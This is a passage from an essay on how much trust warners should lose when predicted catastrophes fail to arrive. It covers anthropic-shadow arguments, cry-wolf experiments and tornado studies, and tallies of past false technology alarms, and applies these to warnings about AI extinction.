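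A warner can reasonably push back a predicted date. If the doctor in the drug example had been certain that a fatal dose existed, he would at first have thought it equally likely to be above or below 1,000 mg. Once the patient had survived 500 mg, he would have moved that midpoint to 1,250 mg, a rise of 250 mg in the estimate for a rise of 500 mg in the dose. In general, when a danger is really growing, its expected date should move back by less than a year for each year that passes. A warner who pushes his date back a full year every year is forecasting as if the chance were constant, even if he says it is rising, unless he can point to new evidence that progress has slowed.

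*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the mood among people worried about AI to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a looping note seems to rise forever. Its writer asked them to stop and reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in 2025. He admitted that he couldn't define "basically", so his test doesn't fully remove the vagueness it was meant to fix.

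Commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* rightly objected that a single deadline for a whole community is unfair to most of its members. One thought that most people he knew with fairly short timelines pointed to 2032–2037, and that an uneventful 2028 would leave something like 80 per cent of the registered predictions untouched. Another preferred 2032 or 2034, because he expected growth in computing power to have slowed by then. A third, who had helped write *AI 2027*, the scenario that the post took as its test case, said he had sincerely believed the timeline was that short. He now gave even odds by the end of 2028, having pushed his estimate back by about a year over the previous twelve months. One such revision proves little, but several in a row would be worrying. The remedy is for each warner to state in advance his own deadline and what he will conclude if nothing has happened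 by then.

The post also covers a possible excuse, which is that the catastrophe didn't happen because the warning went viral and people acted on it. This can be true, and then the warner deserves credit. But he should say beforehand what people would have to do to prevent the event, so that others can check whether they did it.

Warners can also keep predicting the same catastrophe while changing their explanation of how it will happen. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that this is how fears of technology survive. In its account, people first feared that nuclear war would end civilization by blast, then by radiation, and from the 1980s by a winter caused by smoke blocking the sun, while fears about industry moved from overpopulation and pollution to global warming. This history is contestable. The essay's two main examples, smoke from oil fires in 1991 and from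 Canadian wildfires in 2017, don't justify how confidently it dismisses nuclear winter. It also counts against the warners several problems that, by its own telling, governments solved by requiring cleaner industry. Global warming is also a measured process, and the evidence for it doesn't weaken because someone else was wrong about famine. Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves separate evaluation. The criticism applies best to individuals, since someone who has already predicted the same catastrophe by three different mechanisms should find it harder to be taken seriously when proposing a fourth.

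### Who would record a correct warning of extinction?

These calculations treat a quiet year as evidence. For human extinction that may seem invalid, since nobody could observe an extinction after it happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that treating survival as evidence does mislead people. The shadow consists of the events that people can't find in their own past because those events would have left nobody alive to look.

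Their example is a supervolcano that has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given million years, with humanity having a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such planets, 50 would have an eruption, and people would survive on five of those. Of the 55 planets still inhabited, only five, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who judge by their own history will put the chance at 9 per cent when it is really 50, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the underestimate, and for events certain to kill everyone the three authors recommend "no confidence" in estimates from history.

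The original argument was mainly about asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends it to people who predict the end of the world. Survivors only ever see the predictions that failed, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." If that were right, someone who warns of extinction should lose no trust when nothing happens.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks that this leaves out half the evidence. Survivors do tend to see fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but survival is also more likely where the rate is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the frequency in a long historical record is a fair guide to the real rate. Suppose every eruption is fatal, and 100 planets have the volcano while another 100 don't. After ten million years, all the planets without it still have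 inhabitants, but each planet with it has only about a one in a thousand chance of still having them. Anyone still alive is therefore very probably on a safe planet.

He also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen it wiped out but didn't, so she can obviously conclude that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about the volcano, and they differ only in who they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes.

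*Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches the same conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. He pulls the trigger and lives. In comments on a draft, Jonas Moss at first defended the view that the player has learned nothing about which gun he holds, since he could never have observed the alternative. In the essay's reply, the player gets a second round and can keep his gun or swap. If he keeps it, his chance of surviving both rounds is about even. If he swaps, it is about one in 1,000, because he has to fire the dangerous gun once. He should therefore keep his gun, but he would have no reason to prefer it if surviving the first round had taught him nothing.

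According to the essay, the anthropic shadow argument holds only if we assume a great many inhabited planets and compare ourselves solely with observers at the same point in their planet's history. That is a very specific choice of reference class, and Bostrom himself has written that sound reasoning of this kind shouldn't depend heavily on such a choice. The critics have the stronger case, so quiet years do count as evidence against a warning of extinction, even though nobody would have survived an extinction to observe it.

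How much quiet years count against a warning depends on how many there are. Modern humans have survived for about 200,000 years. Thomas, citing earlier work, reports that this record favours a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million a year over one of seven in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. But almost none of those years had any AI. Ten quiet years are enough to discredit a claim that the risk is 50 per cent a year, but they lower the probability of a claim of 2 per cent a year only from 50 to 45 per cent. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there have been no quiet years with one.

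Someone who warns of extinction can therefore lose trust but can never gain it by being proved right, while someone who says there is no danger can only gain. A fairer test is to score events that should come before extinction if the warner is right, and that the warner and the sceptic expect to different degrees. Suppose a warner gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will cause a worldwide power cut by a certain date, and a sceptic gives 15 per cent. If it happens, the odds that the warner is right rather than the sceptic quadruple. If it doesn't, they roughly halve. Hinton's AI "Chernobyl" would be this kind of test if he attached a probability to it.

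Commenters on the 2028 proposal suggested watching whether companies start building training centres that draw 5 gigawatts of power in 2027–28, and whether the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing. Both are easy to check, but they are evidence about how fast AI will improve, and a forecaster could get both right and still be wrong about extinction. For asteroids, Ćirković and colleagues similarly suggest estimating how often giant impacts happen from the smaller, more frequent ones, and comparing the result with craters elsewhere in the solar system. Astronomers can do that because they can measure how the number of impacts falls as their size increases, but nobody has a comparable curve linking AI accidents to human extinction.

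## Do repeated false alarms make people stop listening?

By Bayes' rule, two quiet days should barely have reduced the village's trust in the boy who shouted "5 per cent". Real listeners may lose more trust than that. The *cry-wolf effect* is the fall in people's trust or response after they experience false alarms. Researchers have looked for it in students, drivers and people who live where tornadoes are common. It usually appears in laboratory experiments. Evidence from outside the laboratory conflicts, and most of it concerns dangers that people already know.

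### In the laboratory

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes a long series of experiments on what Breznitz called the false alarm effect. The first experiments exposed people to a simple threat, and later ones added complications such as a way to protect themselves, time pressure or an explanation of why the last alarm had been false. The effect was fairly strong and reliable. Breznitz came to think of false alarms as weapons, because a few of them, deliberate or not, can leave people undefended against the next danger.

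People don't always stop responding to alarms after repeated false ones. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviews experiments in which people reacted more slowly to alarms that had been right less often. In other experiments, people responded to roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true, or they responded to all of them or none.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect with weather forecasts. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. Most students received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied the chance of freezing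 at which it recommended salting. LeClerc's dissertation gives the results for 354 students, after excluding 34 who salted every night or seemed not to take the task seriously.

| Aid recommends salt from | False alarms | Frosts missed, of 18 | False alarm ratio | Money left by always obeying | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 38 | 0 | 68% | $14,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
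| 20% chance | 29 | 2 | 64% | $15,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% chance | 18 | 6 | 60% | $10,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% chance | 8 | 11 | 53% | $0 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice no more often than students who never saw it.

Trust rose by 0.43 points from the top row to the bottom as false alarms became rarer. That is a little under half the typical spread between students, so the cry-wolf effect was real but moderate. Compliance rose at first, then fell back to zero with the 40 per cent aid, which missed 11 of the 18 frosts. Students rated that aid the most trustworthy, by a very small margin, but ignored its advice. This was sensible, because always obeying it would have left them with no money. LeClerc suspects that the misses discouraged students from following the aid, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of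 error, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses.

Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters could restore compliance by raising their threshold, but LeClerc found little support for this. Among students who received only advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent had no statistically detectable effect on trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. Telling students the chance of frost helped more. At the 20 per cent threshold, this raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could have been due to chance.

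Bolton and Katok found a similar advantage for probabilities in a game that 240 students played for 100 rounds each. In each round a player either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. For half the players the cost was 75 tokens. The loss struck half the time on average, so without a forecast they did best to take the risk. A forecast was useful to them mainly when it showed that the danger was high enough to justify paying. In those cases, players who saw the probability paid 88 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for players who received only a firm recommendation. Firm recommendations did slightly better when the advice was to carry on as usual.

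The cry-wolf effect accounts for part of the gap. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that, among equally experienced players, each wrong forecast lowered the odds of following the next recommendation to change course by about 5 per cent if players could see the probability and about 9 per cent if they couldn't. The wrong forecasts they counted include both false alarms and reassurances that were followed by a loss. In a second study, they explained to some players how they had worked out the recommendations from the probabilities, but this made little difference. That suggests a warner needs to give the probability itself as well as assure people that he has weighed the risk.

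False alarms may do more damage than other mistakes. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments. In the first, a warning sound that was 80 per cent reliable, and whose only mistakes were in timing, helped people spot road hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner. In the second, the mistakes included false alarms, and the sound didn't help, however reliable it was. False alarms may not fully explain the difference, because hazards were also more common in one experiment than in the other.

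People may trust even a good alarm less than it deserves. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones with the help of an automatic cue. For half of the students, the cue was right nine times in ten. They relied on it too little, even though it was more accurate than they were alone. Students who learned after each decision whether they had been right trusted the cue more and used it better.

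### Tornadoes, hurricanes and a volcano

People who ignore a tornado warning can die, so the stakes are much higher than the few dollars students could lose. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter looked for the cry-wolf effect by comparing casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more expected injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over areas of different sizes and periods of different lengths.

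If they are right, a false alarm does more harm than the wasted climb counted in the cost-loss rule, because it also makes the next warning less effective. Simmons and Sutter doubted that forecasters could save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States about tornado warnings. Neither the false alarm ratio in someone's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person would take protective action. Residents didn't know the record well enough to react to it. About 75 per cent of American tornado warnings were false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that, and their guesses were unrelated to their own county's ratio. People who thought false alarms were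 more common were also more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

Both findings could be right, because a small change in behaviour can have a large effect on deaths. Suppose that 80 per cent of people take shelter when warned, and that the rest are ten times as likely to die. If false alarms lead another 5 per cent of the population to stay where they are, deaths rise by 16 per cent, which is within Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey could miss this if people report what they know they should do instead of what they actually do. It could also miss people who still take shelter but two minutes later than they used to, and slower reactions are one effect that laboratory experiments find.

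The casualty study's result may have a cause other than lost trust. Some places may have storms that are both hard to forecast and unusually deadly, so they would have more false alarms and more deaths even if nobody had lost trust. Simmons and Sutter allowed for other differences between tornadoes, but a study of this kind can't rule out every one. The two teams also studied different regions and periods. The surveys are strong evidence against the simplest version of the cry-wolf story, in which residents keep track of their county's false alarms and lose trust as the record worsens. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that false alarms make people slower or more careless without their realizing it.

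LeClerc cites an analysis which found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again in a later emergency. People also stay at home for reasons that have little to do with false alarms. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40 per cent of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders, although officials had warned them of "certain death". Some people in hurricane-prone areas prefer to decide for themselves because they feel that official warnings ignore their circumstances.

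The effect matters more if a good warning system has to raise many false alarms. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) estimate that a computer forecast would have cut losses by about 90 per cent at Ontake, a Japanese volcano whose eruption killed 63 people in 2014, but would have raised 40 false alarms for one eruption. The estimate assumes that people would have acted on the alerts despite the false alarms. The researchers favour such a cautious threshold for alerts only if the authorities can keep the public's trust. That threshold may be feasible at Ontake because officials can close a mountain path even if hikers don't believe them, but people who can only issue warnings depend on being believed.

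### Forty-eight failed apocalypses

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck examined 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. According to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), all 48 whose dates had passed by the end of 2020 had failed, whereas forecast frosts and tornadoes do sometimes arrive. About 43 per cent of the 79 gave no hint of uncertainty about the date.

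The average time until the predicted catastrophe also barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 made later. That doesn't show that anyone kept moving a deadline, because an average taken over many people can stay the same even if each of them sticks to one date. Rode and Fischbeck do name two people who repeated their warnings. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted environmental collapse since 1970 and described it as a near certainty. Prince Charles set a new deadline for the collapse of ecosystems after an old one had passed, but he was warning of what would happen if nobody acted.

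Rode and Fischbeck argue that such failures undermine trust in climate science, including its well-established parts. A scientist's correct forecast of sea-level rise may be discredited because someone used it to predict that a city would flood, and people then built a sea wall that prevented the flood. This argument is plausible, but Rode and Fischbeck studied the predictions and didn't measure anyone's trust. Their sample is also limited because they compiled it from online sources and internet searches, which are likely to turn up the predictions that attracted the most attention (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019, *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*).

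Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. This put scientists at a disadvantage, because 81 per cent of their forecasts mentioned it, compared with less than half of those by non-scientists. The public may therefore judge a whole field by its most confident and least qualified forecasters. Hinton's doubts on *Newsnight* likewise got less attention than his 10 per cent figure. Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions regularly and to state their uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate they are before having to judge a big prediction.

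### People who keep quiet

Fear of being blamed for a false alarm can also stop people from giving even a first warning. Four researchers examined this in ten studies. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. The researchers told half of them that their names would be public and the other half that they would remain anonymous, and assured everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. The named group also feared blame more, at 4.12 against 2.90.

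The difference in willingness is modest, both averages are above the middle of the scale, and the people in this experiment were only imagining the blame. But people fear blame more when they warn of an unlikely disaster, which is the kind of warning most likely to look foolish afterwards. Another 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when they were warning of the unlikely storm.

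In one of the studies, which dealt with AI directly, researchers asked 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning of one AI danger that was unlikely but severe and another that was likely but milder. They told them to treat the two as equally important to prepare for. Respondents worried more about criticism for warning of the unlikely danger, with an average of 3.56 against 2.96 for the likely one. They had some reason to worry, because judges and lawyers in a further study thought a warning less justified if the danger then failed to appear, although the warner couldn't have known this in advance. Stating how unlikely the danger was gave some protection, as people then found the warner more trustworthy and less to blame.

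Because of this reluctance, the first people to speak up will tend to be those with the highest estimates or the least to lose, and outsiders may never hear from colleagues who privately think the chance is 2 per cent. Participants were also much more willing to warn if others had already done so. When one resignation leads to a dozen more warnings, some of those people may have held their views for years and spoken up once it became safer. Their warnings are still evidence of what people in the field believe, but a sudden increase in warnings doesn't necessarily mean that the danger has grown.

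### Does any of this carry over to AI?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people a series of AI warnings, waits for the predicted dates to pass and then measures whether they believe the next warning. The crying-wolf problem that Roose described may be real, but he was offering an impression rather than a measured effect like LeClerc's.

Ordinary opinion polls can't show whether unfulfilled warnings about AI have made people stop listening. If people worried more or less about AI in late 2026 than in 2023, those warnings might be responsible, but so might their experience with chatbots, fears about their jobs or reports of accidents. A poll could help if researchers repeatedly asked the same people which warnings they remembered, whether they thought those warnings had failed, and how far they believed a new one. The size of the audience for Coxon's posts shows that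 people were still willing to read about the danger after years of earlier warnings, but not how many of them believed him.

The laboratory results probably apply best to warnings that give a date for a smaller event, such as Hinton's warning of a worldwide power cut. If several such predictions from one person fail, a reasonable guess is that people will trust that person moderately less, and that the loss of trust will be smaller if the predictions included probabilities.

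Extinction warnings are a harder case. The students saw 18 freezing nights in 60, and each correct warning could repair some of the damage from the false ones. Extinction warnings can't regain trust this way, so it might fall further than it did in the experiments. Wiczorek and Meyer's remedy of telling people after each decision whether they had been right isn't available either. On the other hand, a false alarm cost the students $1,000, while most people who read that AI could kill everyone go to work as usual the next day, so they may resent a false alarm less. Listeners may also decide at quite different times that an undated warning has failed.

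Experience also changes how people treat rare events. LeClerc describes research in which people give too much weight to a small probability when they only read about it, but too little after many occasions when nothing happened. People know AI catastrophe only from descriptions, which might make them more fearful than the odds justify. Years of living with harmless chatbots might make them less fearful than they should be. People also sometimes treat a probability near zero as zero. Nobody has measured which of these tendencies is strongest for AI.

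If people do lose trust, they probably won't lose it equally in all advice. In Bolton and Katok's game, false alarms made players less willing to change course but no less willing to carry on as usual. Bolton and Katok suggest that people who stop believing a forecast do what they would have done without one. Most people would do nothing about AI, so a cry-wolf effect would hurt those calling for new precautions more than those who say none are needed.

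Giving a probability seems the best-supported way to limit the damage, but it has a drawback for unlikely dangers. In an earlier version of the road-salting experiment, salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 17 per cent. When the chance was between about 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the figure salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, and so made worse decisions. Someone who warns of a 10 per cent chance may therefore keep people's trust but fail to persuade them to act, even if 10 per cent is more than enough to justify the action. LeClerc considers giving the risk relative to its normal level instead. By one estimate he cites, a smoker's risk of lung cancer is only about 1.25 per cent, but that is almost six times a non-smoker's. This approach can frighten people into taking unnecessary precautions, and it requires a normal level of risk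 for comparison, which nobody has for superintelligence.

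## How often were past alarms about technology wrong, and what does that show about AI?

People who call the AI warnings a tech panic use earlier technologies as their baseline for risk, as Sarah Guo did with trains and electricity. Their argument depends on how often the earlier alarms were false, which is hard to establish. One well-known body of research explains why such alarms recur. Another attempts to count the false ones, but only in health and environmental regulation.

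### Novels, radio, television and phones

In 1941 Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, published a study of several hundred children who followed crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted, and she compared many of them to alcoholics. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940, so parents had reason to feel that radio had invaded their homes. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

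In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) finds Preston's fears nearly identical to current ones about smartphones and social media. Eighteenth-century critics worried that novels caused reading mania and immoral behaviour. In the 1950s people blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and later television. Orben names the pattern after Sisyphus, who had to roll a boulder uphill for ever, and divides it into four stages.

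Orben's cycle of technology panics begins with *panic creation*. A new technology takes up more of children's time, and people assume it affects every child in the same way. They then connect it with a trend that already worries them, such as teenage violence in the 1950s or teenage depression now. In the second stage, *political outsourcing*, politicians win attention by opposing the technology, as Senator Estes Kefauver did with comic books in 1954, and leave scientists to find a solution. In the third, *wheel reinvention*, the scientists have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with broad questions, such as whether television harms children. They discover only slowly that the answer depends on the child and the programme. In the last stage, *no progress; new panic*, people start worrying about a newer technology before the research on the old one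 is clear enough to guide policy.

In Orben's account, the old fears faded because people found something newer to worry about, not necessarily because researchers had disproved them. An American task force concluded that violence on television was a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier research had found that television didn't make children more aggressive. We therefore can't use Orben's history to calculate what share of past alarms were false. Her cases also concern children's health and behaviour, not human extinction. She thinks somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she fears that by the time researchers have the evidence, people will depend on it too much to change it.

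Orben's cycle weakens one reason for fearing AI. Suppose the public becomes alarmed about 95 per cent of harmful technologies and 90 per cent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 95/90, or 1.06, so public alarm barely changes the odds that a technology is dangerous. Someone who worries about AI mainly because many other people do should worry less after reading about the cycle. But with that ratio, public alarm isn't a sign of safety either, and someone who worries because of a particular argument about AI has learned nothing new about that argument.

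### Four false alarms in 88

The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say it leads to a great deal of needless regulation. The European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which governments ignored early warnings. Its editors asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, building on an earlier analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

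They count a case as a false positive only if regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. A decision to study the risk further doesn't count as action. Later evidence must also show with at least "high confidence" that the risk wasn't there. They take that phrase from a scale for climate science, on which it means 67 to 95 per cent.

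They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most from a few books and reports. For each case, they looked first for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then from national agencies, and turned to journals only if neither had reviewed the question. Counting the cases in their published list gives these totals.

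| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The regulation was needless | 4 | Saccharin |

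American regulators made all four mistakes. In 1977 they required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism doesn't seem to apply to people. They stopped approving food irradiation for many years, although reviews eventually found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest again. The fungus came back but did much less damage.

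The largest mistake was over swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million Americans were vaccinated before the programme stopped. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people.

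This was a false alarm, but it may still have been justified. Ford asked for $135 million, and the last two flu pandemics had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the programme was worthwhile if the chance of another pandemic was above roughly 2 to 4 per cent, or somewhat more if the vaccine would have prevented only part of the loss. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was obviously wrong at the time. The better criticism is that officials never properly discussed one adviser's cheaper proposal to make the vaccine and store it until the flu reappeared.

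### Why 4 in 88 is not a false alarm ratio

The 5 per cent figure comes closer to measuring how often complaints about false alarms were right than how often alarms about technology were false. Hansen and Tickner began with alarms that somebody had already called false, so their 88 cases aren't a sample of all alarms. Alarms that nobody disputes any longer, such as the one about smoking and lung cancer, didn't get onto the list. The cases also include swine flu and maize blight, which aren't technologies.

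Hansen and Tickner made other choices that lowered their count of false alarms. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. This was a harmful false alarm by any ordinary standard, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out of their four because no government restricted the vaccine. They also required strong evidence of safety before calling an alarm false. As they point out, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had declared only one substance probably not carcinogenic, so the case of a harmless product can easily remain undecided for decades.

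The false alarm ratio depends heavily on how one counts the undecided dangers and the unregulated alarms. Leaving both out, so that only the real risks and the four mistakes count, gives 4 in 32, or about 13 per cent. Counting them all as false alarms gives 47 in 75, or 63 per cent. That is surely too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

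Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but doubted even the risks classed as real. He complained that the researchers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and possible statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that such criteria could class a nonexistent danger as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other people might sort the cases differently. Their claim that false alarms are rare compared with misses also goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't compile a list of misses in the same way.

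The study is better evidence about how reliable the critics are. Even if Cox is right about many of the 28 risks the study classed as real, they include acid rain, asbestos in schools and ozone depletion. Critics had confidently presented each of these as a needless scare, so a claim that an old alarm was false needs checking too.

### What the amusing lists leave out

Lists of old panics compiled for fun have the opposite bias. They include alarms about coffee, novels and the telephone, and leave out those that people once laughed at but now take seriously.

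In 1918 doctors published the first descriptions of disease from asbestos. Soon afterwards, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers, but asbestos remained in wide use for decades. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech against adding lead to petrol by Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. He predicted, more or less correctly, that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls the result a catastrophe for global health that lowered the intelligence of millions of children and caused early deaths from heart and kidney disease among adults.

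The same article counts chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, as a repeat of the error. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, but manufacturers disputed the warning. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to cut production.

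A list of only asbestos, leaded petrol and ozone would make every alarm look justified, and it would be no fairer than a list of only silly alarms. Scott Alexander examines what such lists can prove in an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote it after reading a thread which argued that people once feared coffee, coffee was fine, and so AI would be fine too. He calls this the coffeepocalypse argument. In its bare form, he thinks, it is no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

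He then admits that he had enjoyed the same kind of argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction. This shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that superintelligence is possible, just as the coffee example doesn't show that AI is safe. One example can refute someone who claims absolute certainty, but few people on either side do.

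A longer list of false alarms isn't necessarily better evidence, because it matters how the person found the examples. Someone who sets out to collect ten false alarms will find ten whether 10 or 90 per cent of all alarms are false, so the list barely favours either rate (its likelihood ratio is about 1). By contrast, finding nine false alarms in a random sample of ten would be about 40 times as probable if 90 per cent of all alarms were false as it would be if half were.

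Alexander says that anyone who relies on the pattern needs to show that false panics are more common than dangers people ignored. He suspects that nobody has tried to show this and that it may be impossible. That is slightly too pessimistic, because Hansen and Tickner made a start, and weather services routinely record both false alarms and missed tornadoes. But weather services issue numbered warnings for a particular place and time. Nobody has an agreed list of all alarms about technology, or a rule for how many worried people make an alarm.

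Even coffee is a poor example of a false alarm. Alexander points out in a footnote that monarchs feared coffee houses would foster revolution, and that people who met in them did help bring about the revolutions in England and France.

### Six alarms in more detail

The six cases below aren't a random sample either. They are useful because they differ in who raised the alarm, how bad the predicted harm was and how people found out whether the prediction was true.

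Railways caused anxiety, mostly about injury and illness. In lectures given in 1866 and published as *On Railway and Other Injuries of the Nervous System*, John Eric Erichsen, a professor of surgery in London, taught that even slight injuries in railway accidents could cause concussion of the spine. Some Victorian doctors also feared that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad. Another surgeon, Herbert Page, argued in 1883 that the symptoms came from nervous shock rather than physical damage to the spinal cord. Most specialists disagreed with him then, but in 1892 a reviewer of his later book, *Railway Injuries*, wrote that his view was generally accepted. *Traumatic Neuroses* (1894) points out that people developed the same condition after accidents that didn't involve trains. The patients were ill, but Erichsen had probably misunderstood why. However, *Railway Spine*, an editorial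 from the same year, notes that many of the doubters worked for railway companies. None of these doctors predicted the end of the world. Fears about electricity were similarly limited, including those that Thomas Edison stirred up against his competitors' alternating current.

In 2008 Walter Wagner, who had a minor in physics and had worked in nuclear medicine, went to court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. He claimed that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Particle physicists overwhelmingly rejected this. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, explained that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying it. The court dismissed the case, and no black hole has appeared since the collider began running at high energy in 2010.

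Specialists raised the alarm about the Y2K bug. Many programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might confuse 2000 with 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought the problem to wide attention in 1993. Programmers agreed that the fault was real but disagreed about its effects. Predictions ranged from wrong bills to power cuts, plane crashes and accidental missile launches. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates. By late 1999 many governments expected little disruption, though some of the public was still stocking up on food. The failures in January 2000 were scattered and mostly minor. One of the worst was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

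People still dispute how much the Y2K repairs prevented. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and many small businesses did far less than the United States or Britain and had few problems. They conclude that it would have been cheaper to fix most systems after they failed. Defenders answer that the less prepared countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already corrected. The bug would have caused serious trouble in large payroll or banking systems if nobody had repaired them, but the most dramatic predictions are hard to believe because places that did little had few problems.

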